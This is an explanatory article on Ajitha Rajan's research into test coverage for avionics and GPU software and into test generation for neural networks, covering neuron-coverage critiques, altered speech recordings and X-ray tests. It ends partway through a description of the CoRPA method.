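# Ajitha Rajan's research on test generation and coverage for neural networks

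## Coverage of conventional software: Rajan's studies from 2006 to 2019

Ajitha Rajan is Professor of Software Testing and Verification at the University of Edinburgh, where she works on automated software testing and on AI for medicine. Since 2021 her group has published methods for testing neural networks, which include altering recordings to mislead speech recognisers, altering chest X-rays to test image classifiers, and checking for faults introduced when engineers convert or optimise a network before deploying it. Neuron coverage is roughly the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. The term does not appear in any title on her University of Edinburgh list, *Peer-Reviewed Publications*, as it stood in June 2026, or on *Ajitha Rajan*, her page in the computer science bibliography dblp, as updated on 26 February 2026. Her university homepage, where the latest news item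 is from July 2026, also announces several 2026 papers without giving their titles (at the conferences ICSE, SEAMS and ECCV, and at IJCAI workshops).

Rajan's work on coverage concerns conventional software, starting with software for aircraft. In much of it, she examines how far a high coverage figure can be trusted. The same question came up again when researchers began to measure neuron coverage in neural networks.

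### Basic terms

A test input is a value, image, recording or scenario that a tester gives to a system to see how it behaves. The test oracle is the rule or reference used to judge whether that behaviour was correct. For a calculator, the oracle is arithmetic. For most larger systems, somebody has to work out the expected results, which takes time. Differential testing avoids some of that work. The tester runs the same input through systems that should agree, such as two compilers for one language, and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. This method misses errors that the systems share.

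Test adequacy is whether a set of tests (a test suite) is thorough enough for its purpose, or, as the textbook chapter *Structural Testing* puts it, "Have we tested enough". One way to assess it is with a coverage criterion, a rule that lists what the tests must exercise. Coverage is the share of the listed items that the tests exercise. In structural coverage, these items are internal parts of the system, such as the branches of its code. Mutation testing is another way to assess adequacy. The tester makes small changes to the system, such as replacing an "and" with an "or", and counts how many of the altered copies, called mutants, the tests detect.

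For code that sounds an alarm if an aircraft is too low or too fast, statement coverage requires only that the tests run every statement, and one test with a low aircraft does that. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. Both tests can keep the speed normal, so they can miss a mistake in the speed check. The stricter modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) treats "too low" and "too fast" as conditions within one decision, and the tests must show that each condition can by itself change the outcome. Here that takes three tests: low but not fast, fast but not low, and neither. Vendors of the most critical avionics software must demonstrate MC/DC of their source code to get it certified.

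### MC/DC and the structure of a program

A programmer can write z = (a and b) or c as a single expression or split it into two lines, t = (a and b) and then z = (t or c). Both versions give the same z for every input. The table traces three tests through the split version, and its last column shows the result of a faulty program that omits b and computes z = a or c.

| a, b, c | t = a and b | z = t or c | z with b forgotten |
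|---|---|---|---|
| true, true, false | true | true | true |
| true, false, true | false | true | true |
| false, true, false | false | false | false |

These tests satisfy MC/DC on the split version, because they give the first line the three combinations of a and b that an "and" requires and the second line the three combinations of t and c that an "or" requires. They do not satisfy it on the single expression, because b is false only in the second test, where c is true and makes z true regardless of b. Engineers say that c masks b. The faulty program passes all three tests, but a fourth test with a true and both b and c false would expose the fault.

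Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, used an example nearly identical to this one and then measured how much masking matters in real systems. Of the six civil avionics systems they studied, three were parts of a display window manager (DWM), which routes information to the cockpit screens, and three contained the mode logic of flight guidance systems. They added two toy examples, a wheel brake and a sensor voter. Each system had a split version, with at most one logical operator per decision, and an inlined version, which replaced most intermediate variables like t with the expressions that define them.

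The researchers generated the tests with a model checker, a program that searches a system's reachable states for a violation of a stated property. They asserted that a given MC/DC item could never be met, and the checker returned a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that met it. After removing redundant tests, they had a suite for each system that covered everything coverable in the split version. They then ran that suite on the inlined version.

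On the six avionics systems, the suites now covered between 13.6% and 88.3% of what any tests could have covered, an average loss of 29.5 percentage points. Much of that average comes from DWM 3, which consists almost entirely of complex Boolean logic and needed 23 tests for its split version but 463 for the inlined one. Without DWM 3, the average loss is about 18 points. All six systems lost more than 11 points. Rajan and colleagues also report a significance test (p = 0.031), but it adds little because suites that started at 100% could not gain coverage. The toy systems lost almost no coverage because their decisions were already simple, and the researchers took this as a warning against experimenting on toy systems.

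Inlining also exposed useless code. In one flight guidance model, tests could reach 91.2% of the MC/DC items in the split version but only 41.9% in the inlined version, because many of the model's conditions could not affect what the program did.

The 2008 experiment did not count faults, and coverage is only a stand-in for finding them. Heimdahl, Whalen and Rajan (2008), in *On MC/DC and implementation structure*, examined fault finding on five industrial systems. Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, then repeated both the coverage and the fault-finding experiments more rigorously on four industrial systems, using between 912 and 8,145 mutants per system. They discarded mutants that behave exactly like the original program and drew 100 trimmed test suites for each version so that the result would not depend on one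 lucky selection.

They also varied the oracle. One checked only the system's outputs, as testers usually do, while a "maximum" oracle also checked every internal variable. The table gives medians, with each suite run on the version it was generated from.

| System | Tests needed, split / inlined | Mutants found by checking outputs, split / inlined | Mutants found by checking all variables, split / inlined |
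|---|---|---|---|
| DWM 1 | 27 / 450 | 1.5% / 67.8% | 72.3% / 68.0% |
| DWM 2 | 69 / 250 | 85.0% / 88.8% | 94.5% / 89.0% |
| Vertical flight modes | 68 / 334 | 51.2% / 85.6% | 92.3% / 85.7% |
| Lateral flight modes | 28 / 63 | 61.0% / 74.9% | 92.3% / 78.1% |

The alarming result is in the DWM 1 row, where a suite with all the achievable MC/DC on the split version found about one mutant in seventy. Gay and colleagues report the improvement from inlining as 4,542%, which is so large because the starting value was tiny. The effect of structure depends heavily on the system, and on DWM 2 the gain was under four points.

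Part of the gain comes from having more tests. To separate the effect of suite size from that of test quality, the researchers cut the suites built on the inlined versions to the size of those built on the split versions, then ran both on the split programs, checking only outputs. On DWM 1, the reduced suites found 25.0% of the mutants, compared with 75.5% at full size and 1.5% for the suites built on the split version. On the vertical flight modes, the figures were 74.4%, 90.2% and 51.2%. Size therefore explains much of the gain, and most of it on DWM 1, but the tests themselves were also better because covering the harder items required unusual combinations of inputs.

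The ranking reverses with the maximum oracle because that oracle also checks intermediate variables such as t. In the small example, a tester who could see t as well as z would catch the forgotten b in the second test, where t should be false but is true. A split program has many more variables to check. For example, DWM 1 has 576 when split and 28 when inlined. When Gay and colleagues restricted the oracle to variables present in both versions, the inlined suites again found more faults on all four systems. They regard the full maximum oracle as impractical because somebody would have to specify the right value of every variable at every step. The reversal means that the number of faults a suite with 100% MC/DC finds depends on what the oracle can observe.

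The model checker may make the problem look worse than it would be in practice. It tends to return the shortest input sequence that meets an item and leave everything else at default values, so its tests do little beyond what the criterion demands. Gay and colleagues say this probably contributed to the low figures. An engineer writing tests by hand might lose less. But certification depends on the coverage figure rather than the engineer's good habits, and the split version takes less work to cover, which gives a developer a financial reason to prefer it. Gay and colleagues advised measuring MC/DC on the inlined version.

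### Coverage of requirements

Code coverage cannot reveal that programmers forgot a function, however the code is restructured, because tests can cover all the existing code without it. In *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006) therefore defined coverage on the requirements. They expressed these in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, next or eventually. One requirement was that the flight director's cues, if off, come on when the pilot engages the autopilot.

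They proposed three criteria of increasing strictness. Requirements coverage requires one test per requirement in which the requirement holds, and a test that never uses the autopilot qualifies. Antecedent coverage also requires the "if" part to be true during the test. Unique first cause (UFC) coverage adapts MC/DC to sequences of events. For each condition in the formula, some test must show that this condition first determined whether the requirement held.

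The trial system was a flight guidance model with 293 requirements. The two weaker criteria each produced 293 tests and UFC produced 715. The three suites achieved 0.3%, 23.9% and 53.5% MC/DC on the model. UFC called for 887 tests, but the model checker could not generate 172 of them. Those 172 corresponded to conditions that made no difference to their requirement, and some of these revealed weaknesses in the requirements themselves. UFC achieved only 53.5% because many requirements referred to a complicated condition by name, such as "independent mode", and UFC treated the name as a single item, much as MC/DC treats t.

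In 2010, Staats, Whalen and colleagues, including Rajan, tested whether these criteria find faults in a sequel also called *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*. They held that a suite satisfying a useful criterion should at least find more faults than a random suite of about the same size. Requirements coverage did not meet this standard on any of the four avionics systems they tested, each with 600 mutants. On the lateral flight modes, its suites found 17.1% of the mutants and random tests found 49.8%. Antecedent coverage beat random testing on only one system. UFC beat it on three, by 2.5 to 9.3 percentage points, but lost on DWM 2, where UFC found 5.4% of the mutants and random testing found 9.4%.

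The requirements for DWM 2 broke complex logic into simple pieces, so even UFC was easy to satisfy. For plain requirements coverage, the model checker repeatedly generated the same test, which achieved full coverage but found no faults. Staats and colleagues concluded that UFC is usable as a measure of adequacy, provided the requirements are not written in a way that hides their complexity. They called this "a rather weak conclusion". Their comparison with random tests of equal size may be the more lasting contribution, since it can be applied to any coverage criterion.

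### Tests for GPU programs

In *CLTestCheck* (2019), Peng and Rajan turned to programs for graphics processors (GPUs), which run thousands of threads at once, in batches called work-groups. They used published fixes to programs in OpenCL, a common language for GPU code, to find where programmers had made mistakes, and built the coverage lists from those places.

Their tool measures coverage of branches, loops and barriers. A branch is covered if at least one thread takes it. For each loop, the tool records whether some test skips it, runs it exactly once, runs it more than once, or reaches its upper limit. A barrier is a point where the threads of a work-group wait for one another, and it counts as covered only if every thread in the group executes it. If some threads miss it, the program's behaviour is undefined. The tool also seeds faults of the kinds found in the survey, for instance by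 deleting a barrier or letting a loop run one iteration too many.

Code coverage cannot reveal errors that depend on timing, so Peng and Rajan also run each test input repeatedly, forcing a different work-group to go first each time. If the output changes with the order, the work-groups are interfering with each other. This works like differential testing, except that it compares one program's outputs under several schedules, and it needs no expected results.

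When run on 82 publicly available GPU programs with their existing tests, the tool detected deadlocks, conflicts between work-groups over shared memory, and barriers that some threads failed to reach. Seeding faults revealed unnecessary barriers and unsafe memory accesses in loops. The method samples only a few of the possible schedules, so a clean result does not guarantee that a program is free of such faults. Its coverage lists are better justified than most, though, because each item corresponds to a kind of mistake that programmers had made.

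### Neural networks and their code

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel, and the last gives a score for each category, such as "cat" or "lorry". Training starts with random weights, often many millions of them, and adjusts them a little at a time until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples.

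The code that does this calculation is a short set of loops that multiply and add, and it differs little between networks. Processing a single photograph runs nearly all of it. This includes both outcomes of the branch that replaces negative sums with zero, because any large layer has some neurons with positive sums and others with negative ones. One test therefore brings statement and branch coverage close to their maximum. The same would happen with an untrained network with random weights, which can't recognise anything but runs the same code.

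In the alarm example, "too low or too fast" is a line of the program with two conditions, which a tester can list. A network trained to raise the same alarm would hold that rule only in its weights, spread over many neurons, with no corresponding line or branch. To measure coverage of what a network had learned, researchers needed something else to count, and in 2017 they began with neurons.

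## Neuron coverage and its critics, 2017 to 2026

### Counting active neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is active on an input if its output there exceeds a chosen threshold t. For a set of tests T and a network whose neurons form the set N,

neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

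The formula in *DeepXplore* mistakenly has "for all x", which contradicts the paper's own wording. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, print the form given here.

Suppose a network has ten neurons and a photograph activates neurons 1 to 6, so coverage is 60%. A second photograph activates neurons 4 to 8, which adds two new ones and raises coverage to 80%. On a third, the network mistakes a lorry for a cat, and only neurons 2, 5 and 7 are active. The earlier photographs already activated all three, so coverage stays at 80%. A tester who keeps only the tests that raise coverage would discard the one that exposed a mistake. A photograph that activates neurons 9 and 10 would bring coverage to 100% whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

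The score also depends on the threshold, t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one input covers 67% of a six-neuron network at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. Even with t fixed, the score can change when the network's answers don't. In a network that replaces negative sums with zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the answers the same, but the neuron's raw output passes a positive threshold more easily.

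Pei and colleagues showed that neuron coverage can be low even when code coverage is complete. They ran ten random test inputs through each of fifteen networks. The inputs executed every line of code in each network, but neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%. In a network of 268 neurons that reads handwritten digits, they also found that two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared about 46. This suggests that neurons carry information about the input, but it does not show that an inactive neuron hides a fault.

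### DeepXplore and disagreement between networks

DeepXplore, the tool, uses differential testing to avoid labelling its tests by hand. It needs at least two networks that do the same job, and Pei and colleagues gave it three for each task. It then searches for inputs that split the networks and also activate new neurons:

1. It takes a seed input that all the networks put in the same category, say "car", and picks one network at random to be the dissenter.
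2. It picks a neuron that no test has activated so far.
3. It scores the input. The score is the other networks' total confidence in "car", minus λ₁ times the dissenter's confidence in "car", plus λ₂ times the output of the chosen neuron. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance these aims.
4. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the score (the gradient) and moves the image one step in the direction that raises it. Training relies on the same kind of calculation, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the image alone.
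5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the dissenter gives a different answer, saves the image as a test, updates the list of activated neurons and goes on to the next seed.

Constraints keep the results plausible. In most of the image experiments the tool could only lighten or darken the whole picture.

With 2,000 seeds per run, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of the fifteen networks, which read digits, labelled photographs, steered cars or detected malicious files. In one case, slightly darkening a road scene made a driving network steer right, into the guardrail, when it should have turned left. On average, the tests covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer.

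The search can fail when the networks are nearly identical. When Pei and colleagues trained two copies of a digit-recognition network on data that differed by one image, the tool found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

Pei and colleagues tested the effect of the coverage term by running the search on digits with λ₂ set to 0 and then to 1. Across three runs, the term raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They argued that a raw count is a poor measure because many disagreements are small variations on one mistake, and that the coverage term made the tests more diverse. But they measured diversity as the total pixel difference between each generated image and its seed, which shows that the images changed more but not that they exposed more kinds of mistake.

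### DeepTest and the steering rule

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) removed the need for several networks. The team tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that had ranked highly in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Each predicts a steering angle from camera images. The tool imitates conditions a car might meet on the road by changing the brightness or contrast of real frames, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating or blurring them, or adding fog or rain.

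DeepTest's oracle is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the answers to related inputs should compare. For example, adding rain to an image should barely change the steering angle. Because more than one steering angle can be correct, Tian and colleagues allowed some error. The squared difference between the human driver's angle and the network's angle on the altered frame can be at most λ times the network's average squared error on the original frames.

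Coverage guides the search, which applies two random transformations to a frame and keeps the result if it activates new neurons. The search then gives priority to the transformations that worked and continues from the new image. For the image-processing part of Chauffeur, 100 original frames covered 46% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.2. Adding 7,000 images made without guidance raised this to 75%, while the guided search reached 88% with 254 images.

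At λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, 130 of which the researchers judged to be false alarms. The total is sensitive to λ. For rain alone, the count falls from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10. Most of the errors had little to do with coverage, since the fog and rain effects produced 5,189 of them, including 4,112 from Rambo in fog, and the coverage-guided search produced 820. Tian and colleagues compared the coverage of guided and unguided images, but not the errors found by equal numbers of each. Staats and colleagues had applied that kind of check to requirements coverage.

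Retraining Epoch on a random sample of frames with fog and rain added reduced its mean squared error on foggy frames from 0.18 to 0.10. Because the frames were chosen at random, the improvement is evidence for varied training data and not for choosing tests by coverage.

### Stricter criteria and MC/DC for neurons

Full neuron coverage can be too easy to reach. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few training images can achieve it. DeepXplore's results support this, as it reached 100% coverage from 6 to 35 seeds in at most three and a half minutes, though this excluded fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate.

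Researchers responded with longer or more demanding lists of what tests should cover. Many came from DeepGauge, a set of criteria published in 2018. *RobOT* (2021) describes two later tools, DeepHunter and ADAPT, that generate tests to raise coverage scores. The table uses a network of ten neurons in two layers of five. Its definitions follow Yang and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from Sun and colleagues.

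| Criterion | What covers one item | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | The neuron's output exceeds the threshold | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | The output falls in one of k equal slices of its range on the training data | 1,000 if k = 100 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | The output goes above that range, or below it | 20 |
| Top-k coverage | The neuron is among the k most active in its layer | 10 |
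| Sign-sign coverage | Two inputs switch a neuron and also a neuron in the next layer | 25 |

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC into sign-sign coverage by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. To cover a pair of condition and decision neurons, the tests must include two inputs between which both neurons switch on or off while no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer switches. Any suite that covers all the pairs also achieves full neuron coverage, because every decision neuron must be on for one of the two inputs.

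Sun and colleagues' own worked example shows that the match with MC/DC is looser than it looks. Neurons A, B and C are in one layer, and neuron D in the next layer computes 2A − 7B + C. On the first input, A is 0.4 and B and C are 0, so D's sum is 0.8 and D is on. On the second, B is 2 and A and C are 0, so D's sum is −14 and D is off. Sun and colleagues count B as on both times because they treat a sum of exactly zero as on. A and D have switched and B and C have not, so the pair of A and D is covered. But B turned D off, since losing A alone would have left D's sum at zero, which still counts as on. A condition in a program is either true or false, so holding it fixed removes its influence, whereas a neuron can stay on while its value changes a great deal. Sun and colleagues recognised that switching is only part of a network's behaviour, and they added three companion criteria that also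 count large changes in value.

They reported that the adaptation is achievable and leads to adversarial examples. On ten small digit classifiers, their tests covered 86.7% to 100% of the neuron pairs, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial. On VGG16, a large photograph classifier, they used groups of neurons instead of single ones, and 10.5% to 14.6% of the tests were adversarial, depending on group size. A later version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, adds correlation with functional coverage as an argument for the adaptation.

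### Coverage and fault finding

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) disputed this kind of evidence in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Criteria such as k-multisection coverage divide a network's possible behaviour into very small cells. In a preliminary exploration, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout this divided space but very few natural inputs. A method that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find them almost anywhere, and Li and colleagues attributed the reported fault finding to this search rather than to high coverage. The objection applies directly to Sun and colleagues' digit experiments, where the search kept the two inputs of each pair as close together as possible, which favours adversarial examples whatever the coverage target.

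Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity across each layer, which raises neuron coverage. They applied these methods to eight networks for digits, small photographs and driving, varying the settings to produce 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage did better on three properties, with 64 experimental results for each property.

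| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection (how often the attack succeeds) | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness (how realistic the images look) | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality (how evenly the network's answers are spread over the categories) | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The result in the last row arises because some categories activate more neurons than others to begin with, so a search for coverage pushes images towards them. The defect result is harder to interpret, because a method that optimises for coverage as well as errors can be expected to find fewer errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues accordingly limited their conclusion to a lack of correlation and a warning against using neuron coverage as the goal of test generation.

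Unnatural images are a further problem, since a mistake on a picture that no camera could take may not matter. For *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), Swaroopa Dola, Matthew Dwyer and Mary Lou Soffa trained a generative model to recognise the kind of data a network is meant to handle, and used it to check the output of three published test generators. All three produced many invalid inputs, which inflated the coverage scores. To fix this, they built the validity check into the search, which still aims for coverage but generates only valid tests.

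In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues examined whether coverage helps to improve a network. They retrained networks on tests generated with DeepHunter, but the networks' quality did not rise with coverage. DeepHunter also found fewer failures than projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the gradient towards a wrong answer and does not use coverage.

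Yang and colleagues repeated the study with four datasets and nine networks, including a larger network and higher-resolution images, and added a second attack that needs less computation. Both main findings held. They also separated the generated images that had raised coverage from those that had not, and retrained networks on each group. The retrained networks did not differ significantly in quality. Among the critiques, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of coverage, because the same tool generated both groups of images.

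One of their results offers some support for coverage-driven testing. Retraining on images from the gradient attacks did not repair the failures that DeepHunter had found, and retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair those from the attacks. Yan and colleagues had suggested that this was because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, while the attacks only adjust pixel values. But when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to pixel adjustments, retraining still did not repair the failures. Coverage-driven tools may therefore find failures that the attacks miss, though this doesn't show that the coverage score is the reason. Ming Yan et al. (2020), a separate group, also had mixed results, finding that structural criteria and other kinds complement each other.

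### Newer criteria and the state of the dispute

Supporters of structural coverage have mostly responded to critics by changing what they measure. *NPC* (2022) argues that existing criteria are hard to interpret because nobody can say what a given neuron's activity means, and proposes covering paths of neurons that characterise how the network reaches its decisions. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues published Neural Coverage (NLC), which treats each layer as a whole and measures how its neurons' outputs are distributed and vary together. They also set out eight requirements for a good criterion and reported strong results.

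*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, argues that NLC breaks basic rules for a coverage measure. These include monotonicity, meaning that adding a test should never lower the score, and the rule that the same tests should score the same in any order. If a measure breaks these rules, testers can't read its score as the share of testing they have done. The review also questions how the NLC experiments decided which test suites were truly better, because any ranking of coverage criteria depends on that judgment.

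The review ends with proposals for better criteria, so researchers have not abandoned the idea. A large correlation study and a replication provide strong evidence against using plain neuron coverage as a target for generating tests. The question is more open for the newer criteria, but their supporters still need to show that tests chosen for coverage find more faults on valid inputs than the same number of tests chosen without it.

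### Comparison with Rajan's MC/DC results

Rajan does not discuss neuron coverage in her MC/DC papers, so any comparison has to come from outside them. Her experiments with Gay and others and the critiques of neuron coverage both cast doubt on whether structural coverage tracks fault finding, but for different reasons. In the avionics programs, each item MC/DC required tests to cover had a clear meaning, but the results depended on how programmers arranged the logic and what the oracle could observe. Inlining addresses much of this. Neuron coverage also depends on how engineers write the network down, as the rescaled neuron shows, but its critics raise two more basic objections that restructuring the network would not settle. Nobody has established what an active neuron contributes to correct behaviour, and searching for more active neurons can lead away from the inputs the network will meet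 in use.

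## Test inputs for speech and image networks, 2021 to 2025

Rajan and her co-authors published three methods for generating test inputs for neural networks between 2021 and 2025. One alters speech recordings in ways that people can hardly hear. Vision Checklist alters parts of photographs and medical images, and CoRPA generates new chest X-rays from edited radiology reports. None of the papers mentions neuron coverage or cites DeepXplore or DeepTest. The speech paper and CoRPA build on research into adversarial attacks, while Vision Checklist builds on work on evaluating and documenting models.

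### Altered speech recordings

In *Catch Me If You Can* (2021), Xiaoliang Wu and Rajan tested automatic speech recognisers, which turn speech into text. They named their framework SPAT in the conference version, *Catch Me If You Can* (2022). Wu's PhD thesis, *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification* (2025), which Rajan co-supervised, contains further results.

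The method relies on frequency masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one of similar pitch at the same moment. MP3 encoders use the same effect to save space, storing less detail where listeners would not notice. Wu and Rajan split a recording into short frames and use a model of human hearing to calculate, for each frame, the threshold at each frequency below which a listener would not notice a sound. Two of SPAT's three techniques raise the sounds below this threshold up to it, and the third removes them. A listener should hear the same sentence, but the recogniser also processes the hidden sounds, so its transcription may change.

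Wu and Rajan do not try to make the recogniser produce any particular sentence. Their oracle is that the transcription should stay the same, because the spoken words have. They measure departures from this with the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the reference transcript, and S, D and I are the numbers of words that the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted. Suppose the reference is "turn the kitchen light off" and the recogniser returns "turn the chicken light". It has substituted "chicken" for "kitchen" and deleted "off", so the rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.4. All words count equally, so losing "off" raises the rate no more than losing "the", although only losing "off" ruins the command. Wu recommends that future work include user studies and tests based on real tasks.

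Wu and Rajan score similarity to the original recording separately, using PESQ, a telephone industry standard that predicts how listeners would rate the quality of degraded speech. Its top score is about 4.5.

They tested three speech recognisers. DeepSpeech is a neural system with public code, Sphinx is an older system from Carnegie Mellon University, and Cloud Speech-to-Text is Google's commercial service. The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings, and Common Voice, a set of sentences read aloud by volunteers. The table gives Wu's LibriSpeech results for two of the techniques and for an earlier method by Abdullah and colleagues that also needs no access to the recogniser's internals.

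| Method | Seconds per recording | Similarity | Success rate, DeepSpeech / Sphinx / Google | Word error rate, DeepSpeech / Sphinx / Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | 22 | 2.60 | 76% / 86% / 50% | 0.10 / 0.18 / 0.06 |
| Raising hidden sounds | 3.5 | 3.65 | 95% / 96.5% / 97.5% | 0.17 / 0.28 / 0.20 |
| Removing hidden sounds | 2.5 | 3.72 | 91% / 94% / 95.5% | 0.11 / 0.19 / 0.20 |

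The success rate, the share of altered recordings that mislead the recogniser, makes the damage look worse than the word error rate does. On DeepSpeech, raising hidden sounds succeeded 95% of the time, but the average word error rate was 0.17, so the average success affected fewer than one word in five.

SPAT's advantage over Abdullah's earlier method is clearest on Google's recogniser. When the techniques altered every frame of the LibriSpeech recordings, raising hidden sounds gave significantly higher word error rates than Abdullah's method on all three recognisers, but removing them did so only on Google's. On Common Voice, both techniques differed significantly from Abdullah's method on all three recognisers when they altered every frame, but only on Google's when they altered selected frames. A published detection system also flagged SPAT's recordings less readily than Abdullah's.

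To disturb less of the recording, Wu and Rajan also tried altering only some frames, chosen either by their estimated importance or at random. Compared with random selection, choosing frames by importance made a significant difference to the word error rate in six of nine comparisons on LibriSpeech and in none of nine on Common Voice. Importance looks somewhat better when word errors and similarity are considered together. Wu counted the altered recordings that no other recording beat on both measures. On Common Voice, these counts add up to 83 for frames chosen by importance, 62 for random frames and 35 for altering every frame.

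The experiments show that recognisers depend on sounds people cannot hear, but not how often they fail in ordinary use, where audible noise usually causes the errors. The recognisers tested are also dated, and Wu says researchers need to repeat the work on the transformer-based models that now dominate speech recognition. Other researchers continue to test commercial systems with altered audio. *Hearing Without Noticing?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers five commercial recognition services and three voice assistants.

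### Vision Checklist

*Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for testing image classifiers. Rajan is one of its eight authors, who are from the University of Edinburgh and King's College London. The framework responds to the concern that a single accuracy figure on held-out images gives a designer little idea of how a classifier will behave when conditions change. dblp lists the work only as a preprint. *VL-CheckList* (2022), a later evaluation of models that combine images and text, describes *Vision Checklist* alongside CheckList, a 2020 tool that tests language models one capability at a time.

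Most of the tests divide an image into patches. The tester can rotate some patches, cover them with blank background or shuffle them, and can also blur the image. The changes can fall on random patches, on the centre of the image or on its outer part. Three further tests work differently:

- In the out-of-distribution test, the tester replaces the background, for example behind a bird, to see whether the classifier was relying on it.
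- The counterfactual test uses an algorithm to find the regions that mattered most to the classifier's answer, then fills them in.
- The adversarial test uses projected gradient descent, the standard attack that Yan and colleagues had compared with coverage-guided testing. In one example it changes the answer for a photograph of a cougar to "lion".

The oracle is a hypothesis that the tester writes beforehand, roughly in the form "after rotating a random p% of the patches, q% of the images should keep their original label." If p is 50 and q is 90, a classifier that labels 870 of 1,000 altered images correctly does not meet the hypothesis. The tester can try many values of p or combine changes, such as rotation followed by covering.

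Du and colleagues compared two well-known image classifiers, ViT and ResNet50. ViT, a vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and calculates how the patches relate, while ResNet50 slides small filters across the image. For everyday objects, they used the Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. They also used four datasets with changed backgrounds, corrupted images or other unusual pictures, and two medical datasets, one of chest X-rays and one of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients.

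Covering patches lowered the pass rate much more than rotating or blurring them, and changes to the centre of an image did more harm than changes to its edges. ViT withstood the patch changes better than ResNet50. On the Waterbirds dataset, where birds appear against swapped backgrounds, average accuracy was high but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was fairly low. A map of the image regions ViT used showed that it relied heavily on the background.

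Du and colleagues attribute ViT's advantage to the features it learns. The tests may also favour it, because ViT processes images patch by patch, whereas ResNet50's filters run across the patch borders and pick up the artificial edges there. A fairer comparison would include changes that do not follow a grid.

The system designer receives a report listing the pass rate for each kind of change and the hypothesis behind it. Du and colleagues want this report to form the evaluation section of a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They hope regulators could use it too, but acknowledge that a model card would not settle who is responsible when an approved system harms someone.

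The report can also include visual explanations, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's answer. These are harder to use than pass rates because explanation tools can disagree. When Du and colleagues rotated the outer patches of the cougar photograph, LIME gave more weight to the outer parts, while SHAP still gave most to the centre and one area to the left. A designer who ran only one of these tools could misjudge what the classifier was using.

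Du and colleagues also set out requirements for a good evaluation. One of these, which they call sufficiency, is close to test adequacy. It requires testers to use all the available data, including training data and data unlike it. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small subset of test data revealed only 5% to 10% of the errors that the full dataset did. The requirement covers which data to use but includes no rule for when to stop testing. The checklist resembles a coverage criterion, since it lists kinds of change that the tests should include, but Du and colleagues do not present it as one, and completing it would not show that it lists the kinds of change that matter.

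### Chest X-rays from edited reports

In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) made test images from clinical findings instead of rotating patches of an X-ray, which does not produce anything a doctor would see in practice. They used MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, and sorted the images into six categories: healthy, cancer, enlarged heart, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

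A consultant radiologist with more than 15 years' experience picked out the phrases that point to each category, which took under an hour. The team grouped them into 17 clinical concepts, such as "mass", "infection" and "enlarged heart". CoRPA then works in four steps:

1. It scans a report and lists the concepts present, ignoring negative statements such as "no evidence of". A report on a pleural effusion might contain "effusion" and "fluid".
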